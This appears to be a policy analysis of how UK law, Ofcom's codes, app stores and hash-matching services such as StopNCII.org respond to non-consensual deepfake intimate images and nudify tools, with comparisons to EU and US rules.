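### Making the image

In England and Wales it is now a crime to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, as SWGfL's *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)* explains. The man who made 20 fakes from a holiday photo would break this law even if he never showed them to anyone, unless he reasonably believed the woman had consented.

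Sharing a fake, or threatening to, was already an offence. The law covers a picture that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, so the picture doesn't have to be real, although the police officers in Sophie Mortimer's example seemed to think it did.

The law covers less in the rest of the UK. Scotland prohibits sharing altered images if the sharer intends to cause fear, alarm or distress, or is reckless about causing it, but has no offence of creating them. Northern Ireland has no offence of sharing or creating synthetic images, though its Department of Justice has consulted on both.

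A prosecution usually depends on somebody discovering the image and identifying its maker. The government also wants platforms to act. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, confirmed that ministers intend to make creating and requesting such images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act 2023. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) that services would then have to prevent such content from appearing as well as remove it.

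### Finding a tool

In early 2026 the British government condemned intimate images that people were sharing through Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X. RTTNews reported that the criticism led to the function's removal. Ofcom opened an investigation and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026).

Grok also changed the argument about banning nudify tools, because it is a general-purpose chatbot. The government's proposed ban covered tools "designed exclusively" for nudification. The charity SWGfL objected in *Revenge Porn Helpline Warns About the Continued Threat of Nudification Apps* that a provider could avoid the ban by claiming that nudification was not a primary feature of its product.

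Parliament enacted different wording. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing", which can be a program or an online service, for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant had made or supplied it for that use. The section does not include the words "designed exclusively", so adding a pet-portrait feature to a nudify app does not make it legal.

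A general-purpose image model is a harder case. A reasonable person might conclude that the company behind it supplies it for making all kinds of pictures, even if some customers use it to undress people. If a court disagreed, the company could still avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. SWGfL's objection therefore no longer applies to disguised nudify apps, but it is still partly valid for products like Grok.

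The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who consent to the offence or connive in it are also liable. A company that merely stores a tool for a user is protected if it did not know what the tool was and promptly removes it once it finds out. It is unclear whether an app store, which reviews apps and takes a share of their sales, could rely on that protection. The offence does not cover possession, so a person who already has a nudify program can keep it, although using it on someone without consent is a crime in England and Wales.

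The EU has taken a similar approach through its AI Act. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market if it creates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate technical safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban also applies to what the Act calls "deployers" if they use a system for this purpose. It took effect on 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes. The ban deals with general-purpose systems more directly than the UK offence does, because the provider's safeguards are part of the rule, whereas in the UK they matter only as a defence.

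These bans face a large supply of tools. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) identified open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudify programs that people without technical skills can use. It found that the safeguards described in a US government report on synthetic content do little to control such tools. In 2026, Ding and colleagues mapped 11 categories of technology that support this abuse, including services that help people distribute the images or make money from them. An app ban therefore affects only some of the technologies involved.

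SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains* cites an Oxford Internet Institute study that counted 35,000 downloadable models for making synthetic sexual content, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Removing a model from a website does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

App stores have the same difficulty. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found 135 nudify apps in the two companies' stores that were available to four test accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy. Some apps kept working on the test phones after Apple or Google removed them from sale.

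The Tech Transparency Project says that people have downloaded the 135 apps 5.5 billion times and that the apps have made $3.9 billion. Many of these people almost certainly use the apps for something else, so the totals do not measure abuse. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) describes the $3.9 billion as Apple and Google's revenue, but the Tech Transparency Project attributes it to the apps, and the stores normally keep only a share.

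Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps, but they have often acted only after others found them. David Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that SWGfL reported about 29 nudify apps to Apple in March 2024. Apple removed them, thanked SWGfL and asked it to report any others. Wright asked how the apps had got into the store.

In July 2026, San Francisco's attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). By October, Apple had prohibited developers from hiding harmful features during app review, according to *Deepfake Protection* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software. Such a rule is needed. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes explicit image generators inside apps that claimed to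 offer pet portraits, language lessons or fitness features.

Meta has concentrated on advertising. In 2025 it sued a Hong Kong company that kept advertising its nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram after Meta had repeatedly removed the ads. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* also describes new technology for spotting such ads when they contain no nudity. By then, Meta had given other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses of apps and sites that broke its rules. It noted that the operators quickly register new addresses when it blocks the old ones.

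Each fake needs its own hash, so closing a popular nudify tool could prevent more images than StopNCII.org could catch. But closing a tool does nothing about the images people have already made with it, and some tools will remain available despite any ban. Hash matching is still useful for the images that bans don't prevent.

### Uploading

In November 2024, 12 platforms were taking StopNCII.org's hashes and another 12 or 13 were preparing to join. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that "there should be thousands". The total is probably higher now, since Google joined in September 2025 and other services have started the process since then. SWGfL publishes the names on the StopNCII.org website, and Wright said it lists a platform only once it is using the hashes, so that victims are not misled about where they are protected.

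Until 2026, UK platforms could decide whether to use hash matching for adult NCII. The Online Safety Act required them to take proportionate measures against illegal content, but Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend ways of doing that, did not include hash matching. On 18 May 2026, Ofcom decided to add the measure, ahead of most of the others it was considering.

The new measure is a recommendation. The *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's technology department, explains that a company that follows the codes counts as having met the corresponding legal duty. A company may use another method, but it must keep a record of what it does and be able to show that it complies equally well. Ofcom (2026) publicly warned in September that services without hash matching must prove that they control NCII by "other equally effective means", and that those that break their legal duties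 risk fines of up to 10% of global annual revenue.

Services don't have to use StopNCII.org in particular. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends a database "such as the market leader, StopNCII", and Ofcom wants services to use one that is at least as good. A rival would need its own large list of hashes from victims, so most services will probably choose StopNCII.org.

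The recommendation covers services where users can share images and the risk of intimate image abuse is medium or high, although the exact scope depends on the service's type and size. It includes some small services, such as high-risk file-sharing sites.

Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation worried that unverified hashes, including those newly submitted by victims, could lead platforms to block innocent pictures. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) does not ask for a person to look at every match. It suggests more human review when a service uses unverified hashes or sets its system to catch more altered copies, unless other technology can check the results. Less review may be appropriate when the system is reliable and waiting for a reviewer would leave a harmful picture online.

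Suppose a platform finds the first match for a woman's fake nude. Nudity-detection software could confirm that the picture is intimate, and her declaration on StopNCII.org is evidence that she did not consent. If the software's result is unclear, a moderator would need to check the picture. Under the guidance, services should also examine images their systems missed, such as those that users report. These checks could eventually show how often hash matching misses altered copies of fakes.

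Ofcom began an enforcement programme on 9 September 2026, three weeks before the measures took effect, focusing on adult sites and instant messaging. It also announced a partnership with SWGfL to share information and evidence. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several of them were adopting StopNCII.org. Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name, and had announced no outcome by the start of December.

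Several other services blocked visitors from the UK. This keeps people there from seeing a victim's image on those sites, but the image stays up for everyone else. The victim may also find it harder to check what is on a site she can no longer open.

Encrypted messaging remains a gap because the Online Safety Act bars Ofcom from recommending automated scanning of private communications in its codes. Ofcom's interest in instant messaging presumably concerns public channels and other places where many people can see a post.

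On 16 November Ofcom published its decisions on the remaining measures, most of which protect children. One measure would have services impose sanctions on UK users who share illegal content, and those users could include people who keep posting new fakes. Ofcom will also consult in spring 2027 on technology that can detect a wider range of harms. It has not said whether the consultation will cover intimate images that nobody has hashed.

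### Searching

Removing a picture from search results helps the victim even though the picture stays online. Mortimer told the Women and Equalities Committee that people often post intimate images with the victim's full name or where she lives. Anyone who searches for her, such as an employer or a new partner, may then find them.

Microsoft's Bing was the first search engine to use StopNCII.org's hashes, according to Courtney Gregoire. Google matters more because it has over 90% of search traffic, by Mortimer's figure. Google joined less than a year after Gail Kent explained its reservations to MPs.

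Ofcom's new measure applies to large general search engines regardless of how they assess the risk. If Google or Bing stopped using StopNCII.org's hashes, it would therefore have to show Ofcom that it had an adequate alternative.

### Removal after a report

A victim who finds a fake online can also report it directly to the service. The Crime and Policing Act now requires search engines and user-to-user services, such as social networks, to have systems for dealing with reported intimate images within 48 hours. User-to-user services must take the image down, and search engines must stop showing it.

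The victim doesn't need a copy of the file, only enough information for the company to find the image, and somebody else can report it on her behalf. Both make the rule less strict than StopNCII.org's. But the report must include contact details, and the company can refuse it if it believes the picture is not an illegal intimate image.

The duty also covers other content that the company identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". That should include resized copies of a fake, but probably not a different fake of the same woman. The rule came into force in June, but Ofcom's codes do not yet reflect it. In September, Ofcom promised to consult on the changes by the end of 2026. A company commits a crime if Ofcom formally orders it to meet the requirement and it fails to do so without a reasonable excuse.

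In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act sets the same 48-hour limit and also covers synthetic images. Congress passed it in 2025 and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a reporting process. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, a narrower duty than the UK's. Neither deadline requires a company to act on a report made to another, but every participating platform can use a StopNCII.org hash.

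The person who made the images can still keep them after the posts are removed. A part of the Crime and Policing Act that is not yet in force will let courts order convicted offenders to delete them. Police might then no longer have to return devices with the images still on them, as they did in the case Mortimer described.

### Compulsory adoption

SWGfL wants the law to go further and make platforms use StopNCII.org. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that companies deal with regulated problems first, and that adult NCII was not one of them. He also said joining takes little work, noting that OnlyFans had needed about 80 hours of engineering time.

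Microsoft, which already uses the hashes, welcomed Ofcom's aim but told STV News that the framework must remain "clear, proportionate, and flexible". It did not explain its concerns. One good reason for flexibility is that a law naming a single database would tie every platform to that database's weaknesses, such as StopNCII.org's limits on matching video. But a flexible rule also lets a reluctant company spend months defending a weak alternative, and Ofcom has to assess each alternative proposed.

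Wright's argument has gained some support since September, because several high-risk services were adopting StopNCII.org within weeks of the measures taking effect. Ofcom has not said how many, or whether some had already planned to adopt it.

SWGfL has an interest in the outcome. It runs the database, advises the regulator that recommends it, and told companies in September that StopNCII.org is "the most efficient and effective means" of complying. It may also gain an official role. Ministers must now designate a registry to give internet companies information about NCII, and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet names the Revenge Porn Helpline as an example. Osborne Clarke notes that regulated companies may have to pay fees for such a register. SWGfL is still well informed because of its casework, but there seems to be no independent comparison of StopNCII.org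 with other ways of preventing the same uploads.

Legal requirements would also achieve little with sites that ignore the law. Some sites exist to share this material, and Ofcom cannot in practice enforce the law against them. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee about one offender whose victims' images SWGfL had reported 162,000 times. About 4,000 of the images were still online nearly three years after his conviction.

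SWGfL wants internet providers to block UK access to these sites, as they do for child sexual abuse material. Providers have told SWGfL that they cannot, because the images themselves are not illegal. *Supplementary written evidence submitted by David Wright CBE, CEO SWGfL* disputes ministers' claims that the Online Safety Act solved this problem, because the Act criminalises sharing an image but does not make the image itself illegal.

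The Crime and Policing Act partly addresses this. According to Osborne Clarke, ministers can now appoint "trusted flaggers" to report intimate images to internet access providers as well as to platforms. A survivor quoted in Wright's evidence, a Helpline client for more than five years, said blocking her images in Britain alone would let her start to take back control of her life.
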